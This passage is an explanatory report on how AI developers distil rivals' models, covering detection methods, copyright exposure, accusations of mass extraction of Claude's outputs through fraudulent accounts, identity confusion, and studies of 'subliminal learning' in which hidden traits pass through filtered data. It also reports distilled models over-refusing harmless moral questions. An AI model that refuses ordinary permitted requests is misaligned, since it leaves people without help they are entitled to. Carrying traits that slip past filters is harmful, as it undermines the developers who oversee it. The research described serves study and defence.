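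### Detecting training on rewritten text

Proof is difficult partly for technical reasons. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly the usual tests for training data perform on rewritten text. These tests depend on memorization. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so an owner can compare the probabilities it gives the original articles with those it gives similar articles that it can't have seen.

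The team fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles and another on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. A test based on the model's loss, which is lower for text the model predicts well, separated used from unused articles perfectly for the first copy. For the second, it ranked a used article above an unused one only 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Four other tests scored between 52 and 60 percent. The second copy had memorized the lyrical versions, so it predicted the original sentences only slightly better than sentences from unused articles.

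Li and colleagues' method, Synthesis Data Reversion (SDR), tries to recreate the kind of rewriting that the developer used. It starts with 23 broad types of writing, such as lyrics, news and instructions. Another model rewrites the opening sentences of some of the owner's texts in each type, and the suspect model continues them. SDR then computes how confident the suspect model is:

Conf(r) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) Σᵢ max_w P(w | text before token i of continuation j)

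Here r is the type of writing, m is the number of openings, Lⱼ is the length of continuation j, and the maximum is the probability of the model's most likely next token. High confidence suggests that the model has trained on writing of that type. SDR runs a full detection test on the five highest-scoring types and keeps the best one. It then searches the model's continuations for details, such as vivid imagery, and adds them to the rewriting instructions if they improve detection. Finally, it rewrites the owner's texts and the comparison texts and applies an ordinary test to the results.

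The table shows how the loss-based test performed on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, averaged over rewriting styles outside the 23 types. The last two columns give the share of used texts that the test caught when it wrongly flagged 5 percent of unused ones.

| Source of the texts | Correct ranking, originals | Correct ranking, SDR | Caught, originals | Caught, SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62.7% | 75.5% | 9.2% | 22.9% |
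| C4 (web pages) | 58.4% | 67.3% | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Hacker News | 54.2% | 62.7% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

SDR still misses most rewritten texts, so it couldn't prove that a developer used one particular article. It could be more persuasive for an owner with a large collection. At the Wikipedia rates, a publisher testing 1,000 articles would expect about 50 flags if the developer had used none of them and about 229 if it had used them all. Because SDR searches for whatever rewriting gives the strongest result, it might find patterns that aren't there. Li and colleagues checked for this with a model trained on neither the originals nor rewritten versions, and detection stayed close to chance.

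The method would be harder to use against a leading AI company. It requires the model's token probabilities, and closed models usually return only text. The experiments fine-tuned fairly small models directly on the rewritten articles, which probably left a stronger trace than one document among trillions of tokens would. Each rewritten text also had a single original. When a teacher answers general questions, there is no particular original for SDR to rewrite, so this kind of distillation would be even harder to trace to an author.

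### Liability and the chance of being caught

A developer that doesn't expect to be caught may act as if the law permitted what it does, but it is less secure than if the law actually did. A former employee could reveal the practice, or a court could order the company to hand over its training data. A plaintiff who obtained the synthetic dataset could compare it directly with the original works, much as Thomson Reuters compared memos with headnotes. But the plaintiff would first need enough evidence to get the dataset, and outsiders can test only the finished model.

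Disclosure rules might help. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, with no exception for text written by a model. But the summary can be a narrative description of the main sources, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, so an author would still have to trace a particular book through several models. They also cite a pre-publication version of a May 2025 US Copyright Office report, which discusses how data generated by other AI systems complicates copyright.

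The lower chance of being caught could still influence a company that weighs expected costs. If rewriting the books cut the chance of paying the *Bartz* rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost would fall from $300 to $30 a book. But if a court found that the company had rewritten the books to hide their origin, the court could treat the infringement as willful, which raises the maximum award to $150,000 a work. A 1 percent chance of paying that maximum has an expected cost of $1,500 a book. At the maximum award, hiding the source saves money only if the chance of paying is below 0.2 percent.

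A developer who trains on a teacher's answers because they are good, not to hide anything, is in a better position. Authors will rarely be able to trace their work into those answers, and the developer has a lawful reason for using them. This makes model outputs somewhat safer than human text under copyright law, especially compared with pirated books and less so compared with bought and scanned ones. A developer who uses a rival's closed model also risks breaking its terms of service.

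## How much do developers train on each other's models?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a leading model's training data came from a rival's models. Commercial developers seldom publish their datasets, and a developer who broke a rival's terms of service to get text has an extra reason not to disclose it. Outsiders rely on admissions, accusations, technical reports and the strange answers some models give when users ask who made them. This evidence leaves little doubt that cross-developer distillation is common in post-training. There is much weaker evidence about how much it has shaped any particular model, and almost none that copyright is the reason developers do it.

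### Admissions from xAI, Zyphra and Meta

Elon Musk made the best-known admission under oath on April 30, 2026, while testifying in Oakland in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. According to the exchange quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Musk replied that AI companies generally distill one another. Asked whether that was a yes, he said "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. Musk had no obvious reason to make this up in front of his opponent's lawyer, so the basic fact is solid. But his answer leaves open which OpenAI models xAI used, how much text it collected, and which version of its own model, Grok, it trained.

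*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, suggests that Chinese developers learn from models instead of human experts because models are "vastly cheaper" and nearly as good. It adds that Zyphra does the same, but doesn't name the models. Developers who pay experts to write answers can get the rights to them in the same contract, so copyright suits over books and websites do little to raise the price of those answers. If most distillation replaces commissioned answers, copyright probably doesn't drive it.

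Meta has confirmed the practice too. When it released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026, a spokesperson said that Meta uses distillation "to learn from openly available AI models and improve our own" (Quartz, 2026). The spokesperson did not name the models. Months earlier, when the project was still called Avocado, Bloomberg's sources had listed Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. Quartz gives much the same list, but it relies on Bloomberg for many other details, so its list may also come from Bloomberg.

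Meta, like xAI, is an American developer somewhat behind the frontier, so both copyright suits and rivals' contracts could influence it. Meta says it learned from open models, as we would expect if contracts discourage companies from using closed ones. But it planned to spend at least $115 billion on capital investment in 2026 and had already won *Kadrey*, so it is hard to believe that it used other models because it couldn't afford human writing.

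### What developers disclose in technical reports

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the Olmo models, says Nvidia is one of the few companies to publish its post-training data. He says its latest Nemotron models are "in large part distilled from Chinese, open-weight models", and the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. So the post-training data that developers do publish contains a lot of output from other companies' models. Developers that keep their data private may differ, but there is no reason to assume that they distill less.

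In technical reports, "distillation" usually means that a developer uses its own models to train another. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reviews the year's major releases and finds that most of the teachers belong to the same developer as the student. With reinforcement learning, a model trained on one skill tends to lose some of another. The most popular distillation method solves this by training copies of a model, each on a single field such as mathematics or coding, and then using the copies as teachers for one student. DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-V4, and Nvidia used it with more than ten specialized teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

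In this method, the student generates an answer and the teachers score every token of it. Training minimizes the divergence D(p ‖ q) on the student's own text, where p is the student's probabilities and q is the teacher's. This penalizes the student for generating tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The student learns faster than it would from reinforcement learning, which gives one score for a whole answer. Alibaba reported that, for its small Qwen3 models, this kind of training gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

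A developer normally can't do this with a rival's closed model, which returns only text. But a developer that uses only its own models as teachers may still pass on a rival's habits if it fine-tuned the original model on the rival's answers before copying it.

Researchers are often more candid in academic papers than in product reports. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.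 These projects were small, but Reuters concluded that distillation has since moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing when computing power is short because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query repeatedly. This supports the idea that limits on chips encourage distillation, but it isn't evidence that the price of books does.

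Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models. Building on another company's parameters may pass on more of its model's habits than distillation does, because the new model starts as a copy of the old one. The investment firm Sequoia Capital writes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Inkling, a Western model, learned from Moonshot's open model Kimi. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's habits through Kimi.

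### The accusations against Chinese developers

The most detailed public accusation comes from Anthropic, which said on February 23, 2026, that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
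| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. It matched data attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A heavy customer with no plan to train anything might also switch quickly, so the content and repetitiveness of the prompts are probably better evidence of intent. Anthropic described these records but did not publish them. It can see what the accounts requested, but can't directly see what went into the other companies' training sets.

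DeepSeek's prompts to Claude suggest that a student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's values. Some asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's text to give its models a trait that DeepSeek had chosen. Other prompts had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would have shaped DeepSeek's models through Claude's preferences more than its wording.

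In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it.

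The agencies may know things they can't publish, but their public account has gaps. It lists the teacher models and the skills each company wanted, with few figures for how much text anyone took. Some dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on GPT-5's output.

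The published replies come mostly from the Chinese government. After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. China also rejected the September advisory the day after its release, according to the Associated Press (2026). Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions. DeepSeek had earlier said that its training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, which would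 make at least some of the copying accidental.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Whether sixteen million exchanges is a lot depends on their length and the stage of training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents that read files and work through many steps. An ordinary chatbot answer is closer to 1,000 tokens. The table compares the resulting totals with Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, which Lambert puts at 20 billion tokens, and its 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

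| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16 million exchanges | Relative to Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | Relative to Olmo 3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.8 times as large | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 8 times as large | 2.7% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 20 times as large | 6.8% |

On any of these assumptions, the text could fill or nearly fill a fine-tuning set but would make up only a small part of the pretraining data. Of the three companies, MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 150 million and 3.75 billion tokens, at most a fifth of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

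The higher rows probably overstate how much usable text the companies got. An agent often resends the whole conversation at each step, so a count of tokens per exchange may include the same text many times. Developers also throw away many answers, and a request to grade something may produce only a few useful words. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, but it is too vague to be sure. The figures may also leave some text out, because Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the agencies say all six companies used several American teacher models.

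The same arithmetic applies to a dispute about DeepSeek's costs. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $25 per million tokens, even 3.75 billion tokens from Claude would cost less than $100,000. The agencies' objection therefore depends on DeepSeek having taken far more than that from other models, or on counting what American companies spent to develop the skills being distilled.

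### Lambert's case that the effect is small

Lambert thinks that distillation from closed American models is useful to Chinese developers but not crucial. He expects DeepSeek's use of Claude to have had a negligible effect. He accepts that the larger volumes at Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. But he argues that volume is a crude measure, because a developer still has to find out which answers help. Researchers have often seen a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the teams behind two open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts, had great difficulty switching to the strongest available teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller, less obvious model.

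Lambert's other main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final ability than it used to. In this stage the student has to generate its own answers, and a rival's cannot replace them. Distilled text can get a model started in a new field, and Lambert thinks this helps a good deal where American models are far ahead, as on a physics test called CritPt. The developer still has a long process of filtering and training to do afterward. The Zyphra author agrees that distilled data is mostly a starting point and that the large gains come later.

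A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, about five weeks later. That is enough time to collect answers and do some fine-tuning, but not to build a large model around them.

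Lambert's evidence is the best available because he has built such datasets, but it comes from open projects. Companies that have worked on distillation for years may be better at it, and Lambert suspects that Chinese developers have innovated a lot in this area. Neither Lambert nor Anthropic is neutral. Lambert builds open models and opposes broad restrictions on distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

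The argument is also about ability, but a teacher model can change a student model's manner a lot while barely affecting its test scores. Lambert's own account allows for this. He says that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because developers fine-tuned them on Claude's text, and that models learn recurring clusters of words through next-token training. A model could therefore gain little lasting skill from Claude's answers and still adopt some of Claude's habits.

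### Models that name the wrong maker

A model that says another company made it may have been trained on text from that company's models. In an appendix to *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own at least once. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The paper takes this as a sign that text from these companies dominates fine-tuning data.

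That is probably right for a few of the models. The Allen Institute for AI openly trains on OpenAI's outputs, and its model named OpenAI. But a model from Mistral named Anthropic, and Mistral has stressed that it built its first reasoning model without reasoning traces from other models, though the model in *Just Ask* may be a different one. A model could also inherit another company's name if its developer started from that company's open model.

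In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested how easily 16 models could be led into this mistake. They wrote 12 prompts that hid a question about the model's name, company or country inside a story, a picture or an unrelated task, and ran each one ten times. If the model avoided the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A third model then judged whether the answer was correct, wrong, wrong but hedged, or missing.

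MiniMax-M2.5 gave a plainly wrong identity in 82 percent of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 percent and Step-3.5-Flash in 66 percent, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The five models that Krishna and Jain identify as most susceptible all come from companies in the US agencies' advisory. This fits the accusations, but nine of the 16 models in the study came from those companies, and Chinese developers may share web data and training habits unrelated to Claude or GPT.

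A model that gives the right name may have learned just as much from a rival as one that gives the wrong name. Grok almost always named itself correctly, although Musk had admitted that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models. The rate of wrong names fell from 74 to 14 percent between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61 to 11 percent between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, though they say this needs further study. A developer can do that, or delete rivals' names from the data as the Olmo team did, and still train on the same rivals' outputs.

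A model may also identify itself as a competitor's when distillation is an unlikely cause. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which told users who asked in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin. Google had little to gain from training on a Chinese rival's answers, and Chinese web pages are a more likely source. When users noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek blamed widely used public datasets.

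Li, Zhuang and colleagues found the confusion in 7 of 27 models. They attributed it to hallucination (a plausible but false answer) because the confused models' outputs differed too much from those of the models they named. This difference is good evidence against a company having relabelled someone else's model, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model trained on some of a teacher's answers will still differ from the teacher in most of what it writes.

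### Web contamination as the cause

If developers don't teach a model who made it during post-training, its answer will follow patterns in its earlier training text. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, and in many of them the chatbot introduces itself. Suppose 70 percent of these introductions name OpenAI. A base model that had learned this text perfectly would name OpenAI about 70 percent of the time when prompted to introduce itself as a chatbot, even if its developer had never sent a request to OpenAI.

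This explanation works best for OpenAI, whose chatbot became famous first. It works less well for a model whose output identifies it as Claude, though it becomes more plausible as more of Claude's text reaches the web. An outsider with the base model could check whether its output already named another company before post-training. If it did, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers could not be the original cause, although synthetic data from midtraining still could be. Outsiders can seldom run this test on the models at issue because many developers release only the finished model, or nothing.

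The web certainly contains enough model-written text to matter. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11 percent of crawlable pages held some in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and that the share had roughly doubled by August 2026. Filtering the pages and counting words instead of pages would probably lower these figures. But if only 5 percent of the tokens in a pretraining set the size of Olmo 3's were model-written web text, that would be 295 billion tokens, which is within the range that Lambert's assumptions give for all the exchanges Anthropic reported.

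Token for token, distilled answers probably affect a model's behavior much more than contaminated pages do. They often come from one or two teacher models and enter near the end of training, when the developer is shaping how the assistant behaves. Contaminated pages come from many models, are scattered among human writing, and enter at the start. But they reach every developer who crawls the recent web, including those that never deliberately train on a rival's answers.

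Copyright could make contamination worse, because restrictions on crawling fell hardest on the better sources. If these are mostly heavily linked sites, where AI text is rarer, a developer that respects the restrictions is left with a more contaminated collection. Visokay and colleagues found rates of 11.6 percent for the most linked sites and 27.5 percent for the least linked. At those rates, a crawl that took half its pages from each group would have AI text on about 20 percent of them. If restrictions reduced the most linked sites' share of the pages from half to a quarter, that figure would rise to about 24 percent. The increase is modest, but it means that legal limits on using human writing would raise a developer's exposure to other companies' models even if no one had decided to distill them.

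## What a student model takes from its teacher

Training on the output of another company's model, whether through distillation or web pages that contain that output, makes models alike only if students pick up their teachers' behavior. Style transfers easily, and skills transfer when the training text covers them well, but safeguards against dangerous uses often don't transfer.

### Why training moves a student toward its teacher

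When a developer fine-tunes a student on many of a teacher's replies to one question, as in the Canberra example, the student's average loss over a fixed list of answers is

L = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

Here the sum runs over the possible answers, q(y) is the share of the teacher's replies that give answer y, and p(y) is the student's probability of giving it. The student computes a score z(y) for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, the softmax. The slope of the loss with respect to one score is then

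∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − q(y)

Training lowers the loss by raising an answer's score when the student gives that answer less often than the teacher does, and lowering it when the student gives it more often. These changes stop only when the two sets of probabilities match. The formula doesn't include the quality of the answers, so the student moves toward the teacher's mistakes and stock phrases as well as its good answers.

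An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the similarity between models. Suppose two companies' models, A and B, each have to name a lighthouse keeper in a story.

| Name | Student A before training | Student B before training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Thomas | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Maren | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Silas | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The chance that A and B choose the same name is the sum, over all four names, of A's probability times B's. Before training, it is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 18 percent. If both learn to match the teacher exactly, it is 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 66 percent. If training moves each student only halfway to the teacher's probabilities, it is about 30 percent.

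The increase depends on the teacher being repetitive, at least on this question. If the teacher used each name a quarter of the time, two students that matched those frequencies perfectly would agree in only 25 percent of cases.

The formula covers only questions in the training set. We need experiments to find out how a student that has learned to name lighthouse keepers will answer a question about politics, or whether it will refuse to help with a cyberattack.

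### Style and skills

The best-known early experiment found that students copied a teacher's style much better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

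The team measured style by checking whether a student's answer had the same features as ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. They set a ceiling by asking ChatGPT a second time and comparing its two answers.

| Feature | Before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
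| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The student's use of lists matched ChatGPT's almost as closely as one ChatGPT answer matched another, but its knowledge didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score of a student with 13 billion parameters fell from 20 percent to 15 percent after training, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. The crowd workers had apparently mistaken confident, well-organized answers for correct ones.

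Gudibande and colleagues got better results from narrow training. When they trained the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose to 27 percent. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that training it to give answers it doesn't know may teach it to guess. If so, two students of one teacher might share the teacher's confident tone but make up different facts, because each would be guessing from its own pretraining.

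Distillation of reasoning has since shown that students can gain more than style. A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, so a student can train on the method as well as the result. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. Alibaba also trained the distilled Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning, and probably would not have done so if students learned only a writing style.

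This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Gudibande and colleagues had found that a student improves on tasks its training data covers heavily, and that a stronger base model helps more than extra imitation data. Developers now have much stronger base models and large collections of worked solutions. The companies that Anthropic accuses also seem to have sought narrow skills, such as coding and tool use, rather than general conversation. Their student models could therefore have gained real ability from Claude, though Lambert's doubts about how much still apply.

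### Refusals, opinions and faults

A student model can also learn its teacher's refusals. When Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on more ChatGPT conversations, the models produced less toxic text because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without paying for its own.

Later attempts to pass on safe behavior deliberately have had mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained several students on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe, even though jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on o1-mini only 3.1 percent of the time. The paper suggests that training magnified the teacher's few weaknesses or made the students forget earlier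 safety training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), by contrast, safety data written by Qwen3-8B raised the safety score of a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 by 25.3 percent. But whenever the teacher and student came from different model families, the student's reasoning got noticeably worse.

A student may also learn how to refuse without learning when. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. Under one kind of attack, the distilled models leaked private information about 50 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary models. But they refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary models. They declined only 8 percent of questions about events after their training data ended, which they had no good way to answer. A student needs few examples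 to learn the wording of a refusal, because it is short and nearly always the same. Learning which requests to refuse is much harder, because it takes many examples of borderline requests, both ones to refuse and ones to answer.

There is less direct evidence about opinions. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that models over-represent majority views when they generate text, so a student may exaggerate its teacher's social biases. But a developer can also train its own opinions into a model. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On politically sensitive questions, the model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its English answers with 7 percent. If Moonshot trained this model on Claude's text, that text did not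 determine the political views in its Chinese answers. The English answers could equally reflect Claude or English web pages.

A student model can learn its teacher's faults. If the teacher invents a fact, reasons inconsistently or mislabels an example, the student trains on the error as if it were correct. Shared errors are most likely where the teacher's answers are hard to check, because developers usually discard a wrong answer to a mathematics problem but may keep a wrong claim about history.

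### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, the training text displays the trait that the student learns. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an exception, which they described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
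3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls.

The copy often names the owl as its favorite animal, and it mentions owls in answers to everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story," though nobody could have predicted this from the number lists.

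Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move in a direction aligned with the teacher's. The main idea fits in two lines if we assume that all changes are small and that training minimizes the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

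Suppose teaching the trait moved the teacher's parameters by Δ. For an input x, let J be the table of numbers (a matrix) that gives how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs on x have then shifted by about JΔ. A student that still has the original parameters and takes one training step toward those outputs changes its own parameters by

δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether δ points the same way as Δ, multiply the two together:

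δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and usually moves toward it. This is true for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument doesn't establish how far the student moves, so it doesn't guarantee a noticeable preference for owls.

It also fails if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher. The student then has a different J, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's comes mostly from other differences between the two models, so the product could be positive or negative. This fits the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which traits did not pass between different base models.

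How strongly a student picks up its teacher's hidden traits depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87 percent of the time when they trained only a very small set of added parameters, called a low-rank adapter. Penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected such restrictions to limit the transfer of hidden traits. Using more number lists strengthened it too.

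Skills can also pass from teacher to student in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) took a Qwen model that counted letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy and collected its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student that started from the same Qwen model and trained on those answers became better at counting letters, but remained far less accurate than its teacher.

### Transfer between model families

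In 2026, several teams tested whether hidden traits can pass between models that different companies built from scratch, which is the important question for rival developers. They found very little transfer or none.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) ran the number experiment between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B in both directions, with teachers that favored cats, dogs or tigers. In four of the six combinations, the student named the teacher's favorite animal less often than before, and the largest increase was from 11.9 to 13.2 percent. *Beyond Owls* also found little transfer of skills between different models. An Nvidia model trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control model trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Direct training raised the Nvidia model's score to 80.9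 percent, so it was able to learn the task.

Tang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with small models and did find some transfer between different models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparable student without a biased teacher did.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
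| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text, and a company that wanted a useful product would stop training earlier.

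The signal may be so specific to one model because separately trained models organize their internal activity differently. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), telling a teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. In a model that was trained separately, the teacher's vector for owls may mean nothing.

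A student can learn more if it sees the teacher's full probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But when they removed animal names from the loss in one pair, almost nothing passed from the smaller model to the larger one. The student had learned the preference mainly from the teacher's probabilities for animal words, which is much easier to explain than learning it from numbers. Training on full probabilities is also mostly limited to open models.

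Traits are more likely to pass between different companies' models through ordinary prose. In experiments that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours a subject, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. The researchers remove every answer that mentions the subject and use an AI judge to look for subtler hints. Students from other model families can still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. The preference therefore passed through the meaning of the text, in traces that the filter had missed.

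If a company trains its own base model and fine-tunes it on Claude's answers, the model is therefore unlikely to pick up traits unrelated to the content of those answers through hidden statistical patterns. It could still pick up tastes and opinions that the answers express, including some that a filter misses.

The risk is greater when teacher and student come from the same open model. For example, a startup might train a Qwen model on answers from another company's modified version of the same model. Small developers often train with low-rank adapters because they are cheap, and hidden transfer was strongest with this kind of training. US developers now build products on Chinese open models, so some of them may face this greater risk.

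### Do distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards?

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American models, so dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely." If distillation causes this loss, models from the accused companies should be easier to misuse than comparable models from other developers.

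*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology requests that any careful model should refuse, repeating each request five times per model. The table shows some of the results and whether the US agencies' September advisory names each model's developer as a distiller.

| Model | Developer | Named in the advisory | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
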